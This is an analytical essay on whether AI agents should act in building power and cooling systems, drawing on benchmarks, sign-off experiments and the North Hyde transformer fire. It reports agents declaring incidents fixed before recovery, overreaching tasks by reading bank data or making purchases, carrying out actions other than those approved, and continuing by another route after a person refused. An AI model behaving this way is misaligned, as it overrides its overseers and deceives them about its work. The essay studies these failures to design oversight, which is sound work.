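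Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) report the most recent scores in *Incident-Arena*. They broke working business applications in 20 ways and gave ten models an hour per attempt to fix them, for 3,000 attempts in all. An attempt passed only if the service recovered under continuing traffic, the repair survived a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and the agent had changed nothing outside its permitted scope. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, passing 64.3% of attempts at its best setting. Averaged over all settings, it passed 59%, compared with 54% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 44% for Claude Fable 5.1. Because there are only 20 tasks and 13 of them use the same application, the ranking is less reliable than the general level of the scores.

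How the attempts failed matters more for buildings than the ranking does. The agent carried out every step of the correct repair in 1,638 attempts, but 672 of those still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent declared the job finished before the system had recovered or while damage from the fault remained. In most of the others, it broke a safety condition, often by making further changes that undid its own correct repair. A building agent that behaved the same way would close the work order as soon as the standby chiller showed "running", or keep adjusting setpoints after the water temperature had begun to fall. Raising the models' reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the pass rate only from 39% to 44%, while the cost more than doubled.

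An agent that diagnoses a fault correctly may still choose the wrong response. Fu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Qi and colleagues in which agents chose an invalid recovery action for 40% to 62% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly. They also cite one of the few comparisons with people, a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. In research on IT and network operations, Bilal and colleagues find comparatively strong evidence for reading data and diagnosing faults, but much less complete evidence for making changes.

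These scores grade whole incidents, so they can't be used directly as q, which refers to a single action. If an incident takes ten independent steps and the agent gets each one right 95.7% of the time, it will complete about 64% of incidents, which is roughly the best result in *Incident-Arena*. Real steps are not independent, and agents can correct some of their own mistakes, so this calculation is only a rough guide. Still, an error rate of about 4% per action would be low enough to let an agent start the standby pump in the earlier example, where the threshold for q was 83%, but about ten times too high to let it re-energise the transformer.

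### Would a stronger model change the picture?

Much of this evidence comes from models that were weak by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4 and GPT-4o make up the largest group of models in the review by Neubauer and colleagues, and Vyas and colleagues deliberately chose small, cheap models. Supporters of delegation can fairly object that these tests reveal little about current agents.

The studies' own results support the objection. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1-mini raised the score on the mixing unit from 41 to 50 out of 50. In *Incident-Arena*, Claude Opus 5 passed 36% of attempts and its successor, Opus 5.5, passed 54%.

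Models are also improving rapidly on broader tests. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that the horizon on its mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

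Results are more mixed on less tidy work. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models also tended to rely on their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings, which are serious weaknesses for diagnosing faults.

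The objection therefore holds for the older scores, and nobody should assume that Fable 5.2 would get only 65% on AssetOpsBench. It is weaker against *Incident-Arena*, which tested models released shortly before the current ones. METR's horizon is also the length of job that a model completes half the time, so a model with a 27-hour horizon could still often fail at shorter jobs. Several causes of error in a building also do not depend mainly on the model's capability.

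An agent also needs site knowledge that it can't infer from general engineering, such as a bypass that someone fitted in 2011 and never added to the drawings, so it depends on good records. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru reorganised AssetOpsBench's data into a knowledge graph and had GPT-4 write queries to it, the score rose from 65% to between 82% and 83%. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 then made almost no difference, so better data clearly helped more than a newer model in that test. They were testing their own company's database on an existing benchmark, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other sites.

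Bad sensors can also lead an agent to the wrong diagnosis. One AssetOpsBench task is to forecast the energy use of Chiller 9, whose power readings are zero for the preceding days. The correct response is to report that the chiller was not running and that the data can't support a forecast. In a real plant, a failed power meter would produce the same zeros. A strong model may consider that possibility, but it can tell the two cases apart only if the building has a second source of evidence, such as a flow meter on the chilled water. In SREGym, adding misleading background disturbances lowered the diagnosis score of every combination of agent and model.

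Rare faults are hard to test for because test designers can include only the faults they think of. Neubauer and colleagues found no study on diagnosing heat pumps, whose defrost cycles and reversed refrigerant flow produce patterns not seen in cooling-only equipment. They warn that a model working from chiller and air-handler data could give a plausible explanation of a heat pump fault but get the physics wrong. Faults also occur together, as when a power dip trips a chiller and corrupts a controller's settings. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) notes that earlier IT benchmarks used recorded data or a single incident at a time, and introduces overlapping faults on a live system.

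Finally, the same agent may respond differently to the same fault on different nights. Neubauer and colleagues conclude that benchmarks based on single runs systematically overestimate reliability, and a vendor's demonstration is usually a single run. Even three successes in a row are weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that succeeds 64% of the time has about a one-in-four chance of passing all three.

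## Does human sign-off catch bad actions?

The pump and transformer examples assumed that a reviewer catches 60% of an agent's wrong actions. That is probably too high for someone who approves requests all day. Nobody has published a catch rate for building engineers, but there is evidence from data centres, nuclear plants and software work.

### How people do without an agent

*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that 92% of respondents to an Uptime survey saw human error as at least a minor contributor to their outages. Respondents split almost evenly between calling its role minor, moderate and major. When Uptime asked how people had contributed, 59% picked staff failing to follow procedures and 36% picked incorrect procedures. A procedural error during cooling maintenance also led to the 11-hour CyrusOne outage in late 2025.

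These figures are opinions collected from about 200 people in February and March 2026, and few of the opinions are likely to be based on a formal investigation. Uptime summarises the result as nine in ten outages, but the question was about any significant outage in the past three years, so the 92% is a share of respondents rather than outages. Uptime's historical estimate for major outages is lower, between two-thirds and four-fifths.

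These numbers count only failures, though a vendor could present them as a case for letting agents act. If an engineer notices a closed valve and stops a colleague from starting the pump, there is no outage to report. Uptime keeps a confidential database of incidents, most of which never became outages, but Donnellan and colleagues leave it out of their analysis. So nobody knows how often people prevent outages, and an owner who replaces them with an agent may lose that protection along with their errors.

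The same figures are also a reason to doubt human sign-off, because staff who skip steps in their own work will probably skip steps when they review an agent's.

### Why approvers miss errors

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described most of the problem in industrial plants. A company automates a decision because the computer makes it better than the operator does, and then asks the operator to check the computer. If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator can't follow each decision and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. An agent that writes out its reasoning is easier to follow than the control computers of 1983, unless its explanation is persuasive but false, like those Neubauer and colleagues describe.

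Limited attention also affects how much human sign-off can catch. Citing earlier experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a motivated person can keep their attention on a display where little happens for only about half an hour. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. They can also tick a box marked "I have checked the trend" without taking in the trend.

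Approvers also tend to accept an automated recommendation instead of looking for their own evidence, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising a web-browsing agent focused on the path it had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page. An engineer asked to approve starting a standby chiller may look only at that chiller and miss the falling pressure in the shared header. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to judge whether an agent's steps are safe while pursuing their own goal through it, which for the engineer is restoring cooling.

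Requests for approval often arrive when the control room is busiest. The International Society of Automation (ISA) considers fewer than six alarms an hour very likely to be acceptable for one operator, 12 about the most that is manageable, and more than 30 very likely to be too demanding. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, the limit of 12 appears in the industry guide EEMUA 191 and in the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, and is based largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write them. Because this limit is a long-term average, it can hide bad periods. One common measure of overload is the share of ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms. The thirty alarms from the 2 a.m. chiller trip could easily push a ten-minute period over that threshold, even in a building whose daily average is acceptable.

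NIH (2022), the US medical research agency, describes in guidance for its own facilities how software can hide the alarms expected after a trip. An agent that groups thirty alarms under one cause also leaves the engineer with less to read, but if it groups them wrongly, it may hide the alarm that would have led the engineer to refuse sign-off.

Finally, approvers lose the skill they need because they get less practice as the agent improves. Bainbridge argued that diagnosis requires knowledge that people keep only by using it, and worried that automated plants were relying on former manual operators whom nobody could replace. Strauch, a retired US accident investigator, found in 2017 that these problems were still unresolved. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) treats skill loss as an often-overlooked risk of AI in data centres.

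Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, found little evidence that adding a second approver works, although high-hazard industries widely use two-person checks. At a British nuclear operator, these checks had become habitual, and each person tended to assume that the other would spot any error. Some staff hesitated to challenge a senior colleague. In medicine, where double-checking drugs is common, there was too little research to support or refute the practice. Risk analysts can estimate the chance of such failures with Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, but it covers nuclear tasks, so an owner would need to test any estimate against the building's own staff.

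### What experiments with AI agents have measured

Three experiments from 2026 measured how often people stop an AI agent's bad actions, and the results range from 60% down to 14%.

The best result comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In one part of the experiment, 34 people from outside the software industry approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants blocked 59.6% of these. They also refused about 6% of the actions the task required, which gives a rough value for r, the chance that a reviewer blocks a right action.

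In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Some of the faults were silent, meaning that the code still passed the on-screen checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants caught and fixed 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39%. In most of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking an approver "are you sure?" would have revealed little. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The seven advanced programmers caught 57% and the six beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

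Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the lowest rate of catching bad actions. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Anthropic's coding agent and replaced one approval prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was arguing for a feature that replaces these prompts, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Engineers responsible for a real plant would probably do better. But bad requests would be rare for them, as they were for Anthropic's testers. This is an important difference from Yan's experiment, where seven of the 18 actions were bad and each came with a plain description of what it would do.

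For the transformer, review saves $24,000 per action at a catch rate of 60%, but only $5,440 at 13.6% and $2,000 at 5%. The saving at 5% is less than the $5,000 cost of the delay. It still isn't sensible to let the agent act alone, because even with a 13.6% catch rate, missed errors cost more than $34,000 per action on average. That strengthens the case for an electrical test before switching.

Anthropic's automated check, a second AI system, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Of the 116 it allowed, the testers stopped six, so requiring both approvals would have raised the rate only to 89.6%. The 89% rate is evidence against the view in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that an AI checker trained on similar material deserves no credit. But the planted commands were recognisably dangerous. A checker in a building would also need live plant data, because the command alone doesn't show whether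 starting a pump is dangerous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Flagging an action doesn't guarantee that people will stop it, either. In another part of Yan's experiment, an AI model reviewed the 18 actions first and referred all seven overreaching ones to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

### Two hundred requests a week

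Suppose an agent sends a reviewer 200 requests a week and 2% of them, or four, are wrong. The number that get through depends on what share of the wrong requests the reviewer catches.

| Catch rate | Wrong actions approved per week | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4 | 21 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 83 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 146 |

At five minutes each, reviewing the requests takes nearly 17 hours of a 40-hour week. The requests average five an hour, which would be acceptable if they were alarms, but they arrive in addition to the ordinary alarms.

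The reviewer also has little incentive to look closely. Someone who approves everything unread will be right 98% of the time. At Yan's rates, a careful reviewer would refuse about 14 requests a week, and nearly 12 of those refusals would be mistakes. After a month of complaints about needless delays, many people would start to approve more.

Now suppose the owner lets the agent carry out the 160 most routine requests itself, such as small setpoint changes in offices, and report them afterwards. If 2% of requests in both groups are wrong, that means 3.2 wrong routine actions a week, all unreviewed, and 0.8 wrong requests among the other 40. Suppose also that each error costs $200 if it is routine and $20,000 if it is among the 40. If the reviewer checks all 200 requests and catches 30% of the errors, the missed errors cost about $11,600 a week. If the reviewer checks only the 40 and catches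 60%, the errors that get through in both groups cost about $7,000. The total is lower even though more wrong actions get through, 3.5 a week instead of 2.8, because most of them are routine.

The catch rate might not double, but the unreviewed routine errors add only $192 a week. Raising the catch rate on the 40 serious requests from 30% to 31.2% would offset that cost. The reviewer could spend 15 minutes on each serious request and still save almost seven hours a week.

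Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, found in a simulation that sending every action to a reviewer who tires is less safe than sending fewer. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers get worse as their load grows, but the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers suggests the assumption is realistic.

### Designing a sign-off request

The owner can limit requests by settling as many actions as possible in advance, either allowing them within limits or barring them. This takes some discipline. When Yan let a third group write its own standing rules, participants chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that were sent to them for approval. Too many requests can also be a security weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks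 designed to wear approvers out.

Reviewers may catch more bad actions if they see all the steps of a response in one plan. Anthropic's users approve 97% of single prompts but reject 39% of plans. They may reject more plans partly because plans leave more room for differences of taste, but a plan also lets the reviewer see where the steps lead. Approval of a plan should cover only the actions it lists, under the conditions it states. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that an agent can execute a different action from the one the user approved, so software outside the agent should compare the two.

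A request for sign-off should describe the action's physical effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage by agents and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without making its effect clear. "Write 1 to CH2_EN" also leaves the effect unclear. "Restart chiller 2, which tripped on high pressure 20 minutes ago" is much better, and a note on what else shares the chiller's pipes would improve it further.

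The evidence for a request should come from a source other than the agent's own account. For the chiller, that could be the pressure trend read directly from the panel, the current drawn by the tower fan, or a call from someone beside the equipment. Watson and Sides warn that a second person who learns what the first expects to find may see the same thing and miss the error. To reduce this risk, an interface could show the engineer the alarms and readings and ask for a probable cause before revealing the agent's. This would take too long for 200 requests a week but is reasonable for 40.

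The request should also include the strongest reason against acting. For the restart, that might be that the cause of the pressure rise is still unknown and a second trip could damage the compressor. An agent arguing for its own plan may choose a weak objection, so it is safer to have fixed rules supply the main ones, such as an unexplained trip, a missing sensor reading or an open work order. No experiment has tested this in a building, but it takes little effort to try.

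The reviewer needs to know the plant and have enough time to think. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An engineer woken at 2 a.m. has had no such chance, so ten minutes to veto an action is probably too short for anything complicated. Practice helps maintain the reviewer's skill. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator training where that isn't practical. A building engineer could practise by diagnosing one fault a week without the agent's help.

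Reviewers need authority as much as skill. A contractor's technician who has to justify every refusal to the client will soon stop refusing. Reviewers should be able to change a proposal as well as reject it, for instance by raising a setpoint by one degree instead of three. Amazon's agent platform has this option, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. A refusal must also cover other ways of taking the same action. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. If an engineer refuses to restart chiller 2, the software should block every other way of starting it until a person lifts the block.

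An owner can measure s most directly by planting test cases. Now and then the system sends the reviewer a realistic but wrong request and records the answer, while software prevents the command from reaching the equipment. One test a fortnight gives 26 results a year, enough to identify a reviewer who approves everything but too few to measure a good one precisely. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Tests may also keep people alert for a while. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task had come in between. The samples are small, but the effect seems to fade quickly.

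Bainbridge opposed artificially raising the failure rate to keep operators attentive, because operators would stop trusting the system. That risk is smaller if staff know that tests happen and learn the answer right after each one. Too many tests would still lead staff to refuse sound requests, so the owner should also track wrongful refusals.

Every request for sign-off also needs a stated default in case nobody answers. Bainbridge advised shutting down automatically where that is simple and cheap, and stabilising the process where it isn't, as with an aircraft in flight. For the tripped chiller, the default could be to leave it off, keep the standby machine running and call a second engineer after ten minutes. In a server hall with no standby, waiting could destroy equipment, so control should pass to a simple, proven fallback controller that can hold the temperature without the agent.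 The default may also be to act, as in fire alarm systems that sound a full evacuation if nobody confirms the cause within a set time. The owner has to choose the default before an incident and test it with the approver's phone switched off.

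## What can an agent do when power fails or a transformer trips?

When a building loses its mains supply, most of the response is over before anyone can read an alarm. An agent can therefore do little in the first few seconds, but it can do useful work before the failure and in the minutes and hours after it.

### From the grid to the load

Electricity usually reaches a large building at several thousand volts, and a transformer lowers the voltage to a level the equipment can use. Switchgear, a row of cabinets containing switches and circuit breakers, divides the supply into circuits. A transfer switch connects the critical circuits to either this supply or a standby generator. Servers and other sensitive equipment also have an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose battery powers them until the generator is ready.

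Times vary with the design, but these are typical:

| Step | Typical time | What can respond in time |
|---|---|---|
| UPS takes over the load | Under 0.01 seconds | UPS electronics |
| Relay detects a short circuit and a breaker opens | 0.05 to 0.15 seconds | Protective relay |
| Transfer switch waits in case the mains returns | 1 to 3 seconds | Timer |
| Generator starts and takes the load | 10 to 60 seconds | Engine controller and transfer switch |
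| UPS battery runs out if no generator starts | 5 to 15 minutes | Agent, or a person already on site |
| Generator fuel runs out | 1 to 4 days | Agent or person |

A server's own power supply can keep it running through an interruption of only about 0.02 seconds. The fault-recovery planner that Vyas and colleagues tested needed more than half a minute. By then, a healthy generator should be carrying the load or close to it.

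Even a faster model would be a poor replacement for the relay, which runs on its own battery. An agent probably runs on servers that depend on the failed supply, or in a distant data centre connected to the building through network equipment on that supply.

The agent can first make a real difference when the generator doesn't start, by disconnecting some of the load so that the battery lasts longer. Suppose the battery lasts five minutes at full load, and the agent disconnects 40% of the load after one minute. The remaining charge then lasts 4 ÷ 0.6, or 6.7 minutes, instead of four, for a total of 7.7 minutes. The extra time may be enough for a technician to start the engine by hand or for servers to shut down in order. The owner has to agree beforehand which loads the agent can disconnect, because an agent may not know that a server labelled "test" runs the payroll. Those loads should never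 include emergency lighting, fire pumps or smoke fans.

Some load shedding is too urgent for an agent to handle. If one of three generators fails under heavy load, the other two can slow down and trip within seconds, so fixed logic has to drop the first blocks of load. The agent can then look for smaller load reductions to make the fuel last longer.

### What fails in the backup chain

In data centres, backup equipment is a common cause of power outages. Donnellan and colleagues report that power problems caused 45% of operators' most recent impactful outages in Uptime's 2025 survey, down from 54% a year earlier, though only 96 operators answered the question in 2025. In the 2026 survey, 129 respondents named up to three common causes of their power outages: 39% named UPS failures, 34% transfer switches and 28% generators. With so few respondents, the gap between UPS failures and transfer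 switches could be chance.

A site with its own generation should keep running when the grid fails, but it can lose power if the transfer to backup fails. An agent can't help at that point, because the servers lose power as soon as a UPS fails, but it can look for signs of trouble in the months before. For example, a generator that took 7 seconds to start in January and 9.5 seconds in June may soon miss a 10-second limit, even though it passed every test. The agent can also compare the resistance of battery cells and check after each service visit that the technician has switched the generator back to automatic.

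Running a test is riskier than reading its results. Donnellan and colleagues note that mistakes in testing or maintenance can lead to a UPS failure or a generator that won't start. An agent can propose a date and prepare the checklist, but a person should approve any test that transfers live load.

### How a transformer fails

A transformer's copper windings must stay insulated from each other and from the metal around them. Large outdoor units use paper and oil for this. Many indoor transformers use cast resin instead, so the oil tests below don't apply to them and temperature is the main warning sign.

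**Winding temperature.** Heat ages the transformer's paper insulation, roughly twice as fast for every 6°C rise. An agent can continuously compare the winding temperature with the load and the weather, which are needed to interpret it. A winding at 85°C may be normal at full load on a hot afternoon, but at half load on a cold night it suggests a failed fan or a blocked radiator.

Overheating and electrical discharge break a transformer's oil down into gases that dissolve in the remaining oil, and the mixture indicates the kind of fault. Hydrogen alone suggests small discharges in the insulation, ethylene suggests very hot oil, and acetylene suggests arcing. Carbon monoxide can come from overheated paper insulation. A fast rise in gas levels may matter more than a high but steady level, so engineers compare samples over time.

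Water weakens a transformer's oil and paper insulation. It can enter through worn seals, including those on bushings, the insulated terminals that carry conductors through the tank wall. Many bushings hold their own oil, so a clean sample from the main tank does not show their condition.

Several relays can trip a transformer, and knowing which one operated helps locate the fault. A differential relay compares the current entering the transformer with the current leaving it, and a mismatch points to a fault inside. A Buchholz relay sits in the pipe between the tank and the oil reservoir above it. Slowly collecting gas sets off its alarm, and a sudden surge of oil trips the transformer. An overcurrent relay may trip a healthy transformer because of a short circuit in a cable it supplies.

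A BMS may show all of these as "transformer tripped". An agent can save the engineer time by retrieving the relay's record, but the record needs interpretation. For example, a healthy transformer draws a brief rush of current when switched on, and a badly set differential relay can trip as if this were an internal fault.

### Why closing the breaker again can kill

After an internal fault, the transformer's insulation may have burned through. A transformer for a mid-sized building might draw 80 amps from an 11,000-volt supply at full load, but a short circuit inside it could draw 13,000 amps. Closing the breaker feeds that current into the damaged spot. The arc turns oil into gas, and the pressure can rise faster than the relief valve can release it. The tank may then burst and spray burning oil.

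Someone may also have opened the equipment to find the fault. A transformer works in both directions, so if a generator feeds 400 volts into the low-voltage side, 11,000 volts can appear on high-voltage terminals that a worker believes are dead. Interlocks on the transfer switch are meant to prevent this.

Two safeguards go by the name of lockout. A lockout relay holds the breaker open after an internal-fault trip until a person resets it. The lockout procedure protects people during the work, and generally runs as follows:

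1. An authorised person identifies every source of supply, including generators and UPS batteries.
2. That person opens the switches and isolates the equipment from each source.
3. Each worker puts a personal padlock and tag on the isolation points and keeps the key.
4. A technician checks a voltage tester on a live source, tests the conductors, and then checks the tester again.
5. On high-voltage equipment, the team connects the conductors to earth, so that an accidental supply trips its breaker instead of passing through a worker.
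6. The authorised person issues a permit that states what is safe to work on.

Before the supply returns, engineers test the transformer's insulation and windings, and sample the oil if it has any. They then remove the earths and locks in a set order.

An agent can draft this switching plan and check it against the drawings, but it can't see whether equipment is padlocked, and the drawings may omit a generator added later. The earlier transformer example counted only the cost of damage. Closing a breaker wrongly can also kill someone, so the ceiling on the risk to any one person applies. The agent should have no means of closing a breaker after an internal-fault trip, even with approval. The person who has seen the test results and checked the site should close it.

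### The North Hyde fire

On 20 March 2025 at 23:21, a transformer caught fire at North Hyde, a west London substation that supplies part of Heathrow Airport. The *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) by NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, traces the fire to a bushing, where moisture had most likely entered and caused a short circuit.

National Grid, which owns the transformer, had a warning almost seven years earlier. In July 2018 an oil sample from the bushing gave a category 1 moisture reading, the worst on the company's scale. Its guidance treated such a reading as a sign of imminent failure and required the transformer to stay out of service until staff replaced the bushing or otherwise reduced the risk. Staff recorded the reading in an online system, but nobody took the required action.

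Later chances were also missed. A new procedure for oil samples, introduced in December 2020, didn't require anyone to check old results. Routine maintenance would have taken the transformer out of service and made a bushing sample possible, although the maintenance itself would not have included one. National Grid planned this maintenance for October 2021, October 2022, September 2024 and May 2025, and postponed it each time. In 2024, for example, North Hyde had to stay in service because of a defect at a neighbouring substation.

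Other indicators looked good. Oil from the main tank raised no concern. The transformer's end-of-life score was 12.7 out of 100, where 100 means worn out, but the score excluded bushings because they are replaceable. Extra surveys were done every three months. Those in December 2024 found nothing wrong, and the next were due three days after the fire.

On the night of the fire, the protection system isolated the transformer in about 110 milliseconds, before the high-temperature warning for its winding arrived. A standby transformer switched in automatically, and no customers lost power at first. But the fire damaged a neighbouring transformer, which tripped 28 minutes later. The standby was on the same circuit as the neighbouring transformer, so it also lost its supply, and 71,655 customers lost power.

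Restoring the site took much longer than disconnecting it. At 00:34, field staff judged it safe to re-energise an indoor substation but not the outdoor one beside the fire, where smoke hid the equipment and could have caused an arc. From 01:35 to 05:36, engineers isolated and earthed circuits at several locations before the fire brigade could start fighting the fire. The outdoor substation came back into service at 09:49.

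Ofgem (2025), the energy regulator, called the cause a preventable technical fault and opened an enforcement investigation into National Grid.

### Heathrow's night

Heathrow has three supply points, and only the one from North Hyde failed. They are not normally connected to each other, because power from the public network could then flow through the airport's cables and damage them. Moving load between supply points required manual switching, which the airport expected to take 10 to 12 hours. NESO found no evidence that Heathrow had rehearsed the unplanned loss of a supply point.

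Generators for the runways started automatically. Engineers began restoring power to the rest at 02:00, reached all the main substations by 06:25 and then worked through about 300 smaller ones. All terminals had power by 10:56, but safety checks still had to follow, and no flights operated until about 18:00.

Heathrow commissioned its own inquiry, led by Ruth Kelly, a board member and former transport secretary. According to *The Kelly Review* (2025), a summary by BCI, a professional body for business continuity, nearly all the emergency power sources on the North Hyde supply would have run out before mains power returned. Few people outside the technical team knew how long such an outage could last.

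Heathrow's chief executive, Thomas Woldbye, slept through the decision to close the airport. BBC News' *Heathrow chief asleep as airport closed* reports that the airport sent alerts to his phone at 00:21 and 01:52, and that the chief operating officer, Javier Echave, called several times. The phone was on silent, and Woldbye learned of the incident at about 06:45. Echave had closed the airport at 01:15, or 01:11 by NESO's timeline. Calder's *Heathrow boss slept until 6.45am on day of power shutdown* reports that the inquiry found the decision would have been the same with Woldbye involved. The inquiry recommended that Heathrow consider a second way of contacting key people.

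Heathrow's *Kelly Review published* (2025) reports Kelly's conclusion that other choices on the day would not have materially changed the outcome. Kelly sits on Heathrow's board, so the inquiry was not fully independent, but NESO's account of the slow manual switching supports her conclusion.

### What an agent could have changed

The best opportunity was in 2018, when an agent reading laboratory results could have compared the moisture value with the guidance, opened an urgent work order and kept escalating it. A simple rule in the maintenance database could have done the same at lower cost and with less to go wrong. A language-model agent would have been more useful in 2020, when someone needed to search years of old results for readings that nobody had acted on. Later, it could also have pointed out that the transformer had a bad reading, overdue maintenance and a fire suppression system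 that had been out of order since at least 2022. NESO found that National Grid had no process for considering such risks together.

Such an agent might also have raised too many warnings. In May 2025, 108 of National Grid's 805 transformers were outside their normal maintenance cycle, and if an agent had marked them all as urgent, staff might have overlooked the one that mattered. The agent would also have needed clear guidance. Ofgem's *Independent Asset Audit on critical National Grid Electricity Transmission (NGET) substation assets* (2026) reported that the audit was favourable overall, but asked the company to improve its compliance with bushing oil tests and remove ambiguity from its instructions. National Grid (2026) replied that it had updated the wording and that a new system for scheduling and tracking maintenance would go live that year. Even with perfect records, a person would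 have had to decide whether the network could run without the transformer.

An agent could have changed much less during the night. The first alarms went to the control rooms of NESO and National Grid, while Heathrow still had power. An agent at the airport would probably have had no reason to act during the 28 minutes before the second trip. An agent at National Grid could have warned the airport, but the network companies told NESO they didn't know how losing that supply point would affect Heathrow.

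Better planning might have shortened the 2 hours and 11 minutes between the loss of power and the first switching. If engineers had started immediately and worked at the same speed, all terminals would have had power by about 08:45 instead of 10:56. Heathrow already had a prepared switching plan, so better planning would probably have saved less time than that. Automatic switching between supply points, which NESO suggests such sites consider, would have helped far more, and it doesn't need an agent. An agent could have made the emergency power last longer by shedding load, provided the airport had agreed on a list of loads it could disconnect.

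An agent would also have found the trip hard to diagnose, and might have offered a convincing explanation without the evidence to support it. Damage to the second transformer's wiring triggered so many event records that they overwrote the data from the moment of the trip, and NESO still can't say which protection operated.

An agent might also have proposed running Heathrow's network in parallel with the distribution company's, which could have been dangerous. Heathrow's staff asked about this option, and the company replied that it would first have to study whether the resulting power flows could damage the airport's equipment. The need for a study ruled the option out that night. A request like this needs approval from both the network operator and the building's own engineer.

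Returning to the mains can also require outside approval. While three large data centres near North Hyde ran on their own generators, the distribution company asked them to stay disconnected, or to draw no more than 1 megawatt each, until a transformer was back in service. Many transfer switches return the load automatically once the mains voltage has been steady for a set time, but a steady voltage would not have shown that the limit was in place.

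An agent that needed Woldbye's approval would have waited more than six hours after the first alert because his phone was on silent. If the agent could act unless he vetoed it, it would have carried out everything it proposed. Heathrow avoided both problems because Echave had the authority to decide. An agent's approvers likewise need deputies with full authority, and the agent should contact the next person when one doesn't answer.

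The following table applies these points to a building's own electrical system, assuming that relays, transfer switches and interlocks keep working independently of the agent.

| Action | Level of authority | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trend oil tests and open a work order when a result is out of limits | Act and report | Nothing moves, and a missed result can lead to a fire |
| Alert on-call staff and move on to deputies | Act and report | A needless call costs little |
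| Shed non-critical load from an agreed list | Act and report | Battery time is short, and the owner has already accepted the loss |
| Suggest which fault tripped a transformer | Recommend only | Records may be missing or damaged, and a wrong cause can lead to a fatal decision |
| Run an extra generator when the site is already on backup | Act unless vetoed in time | An unneeded start mainly costs fuel, if someone is at the control desk and a local switch protects anyone at the engine |
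| Shed load that is not on the list | Act after sign-off | The agent may not know what depends on it |
| Test a generator or transfer switch with live load | Act after sign-off | The test can cause the outage it is meant to prevent |
| Return a large site from generators to the mains | Act after sign-off | The network operator may have limited the load |
| Close a breaker after an overload, once staff have found and cleared the cause | Act after sign-off | Someone on site must confirm that the circuit is safe and nobody is working on it |
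| Close a breaker after an internal-fault trip, or reset its lockout relay | Barred | The transformer can explode, and only tests and people on site can show that it is safe |
| Change a relay setting or bypass an interlock | Barred | This removes the protection that limits the agent's other mistakes |

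## What can an agent do when cooling or ventilation fails?

Cooling usually fails more slowly than power, so an agent has more time to respond. The time available depends on what has stopped and what it was cooling. A lightly loaded server hall may stay within its limits for 45 minutes, but a liquid-cooled chip can overheat before anyone has read the alarm.

### From the chip to the cooling tower

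In an air-cooled server hall, chilled water cools the air that the servers draw in. In a liquid-cooled hall, a coolant distribution unit (CDU) pumps liquid through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to the building's water. In many plants, a chiller then moves the heat into a second water loop, which carries it to an outdoor cooling tower. Some of the water evaporates in the tower, which cools the rest.

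In cold weather, some plants can turn off the chillers' compressors and cool with the towers alone, a mode called free cooling. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) note in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* that the two modes have different controls and limits, so it is hard for one AI controller to run both well. A 2025 failure near Chicago showed that people also find it difficult to switch between them.

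The time available after a failure is roughly the heat that the remaining water, air and metal can absorb, divided by the heat load:

time = mass × specific heat × permitted temperature rise ÷ heat load

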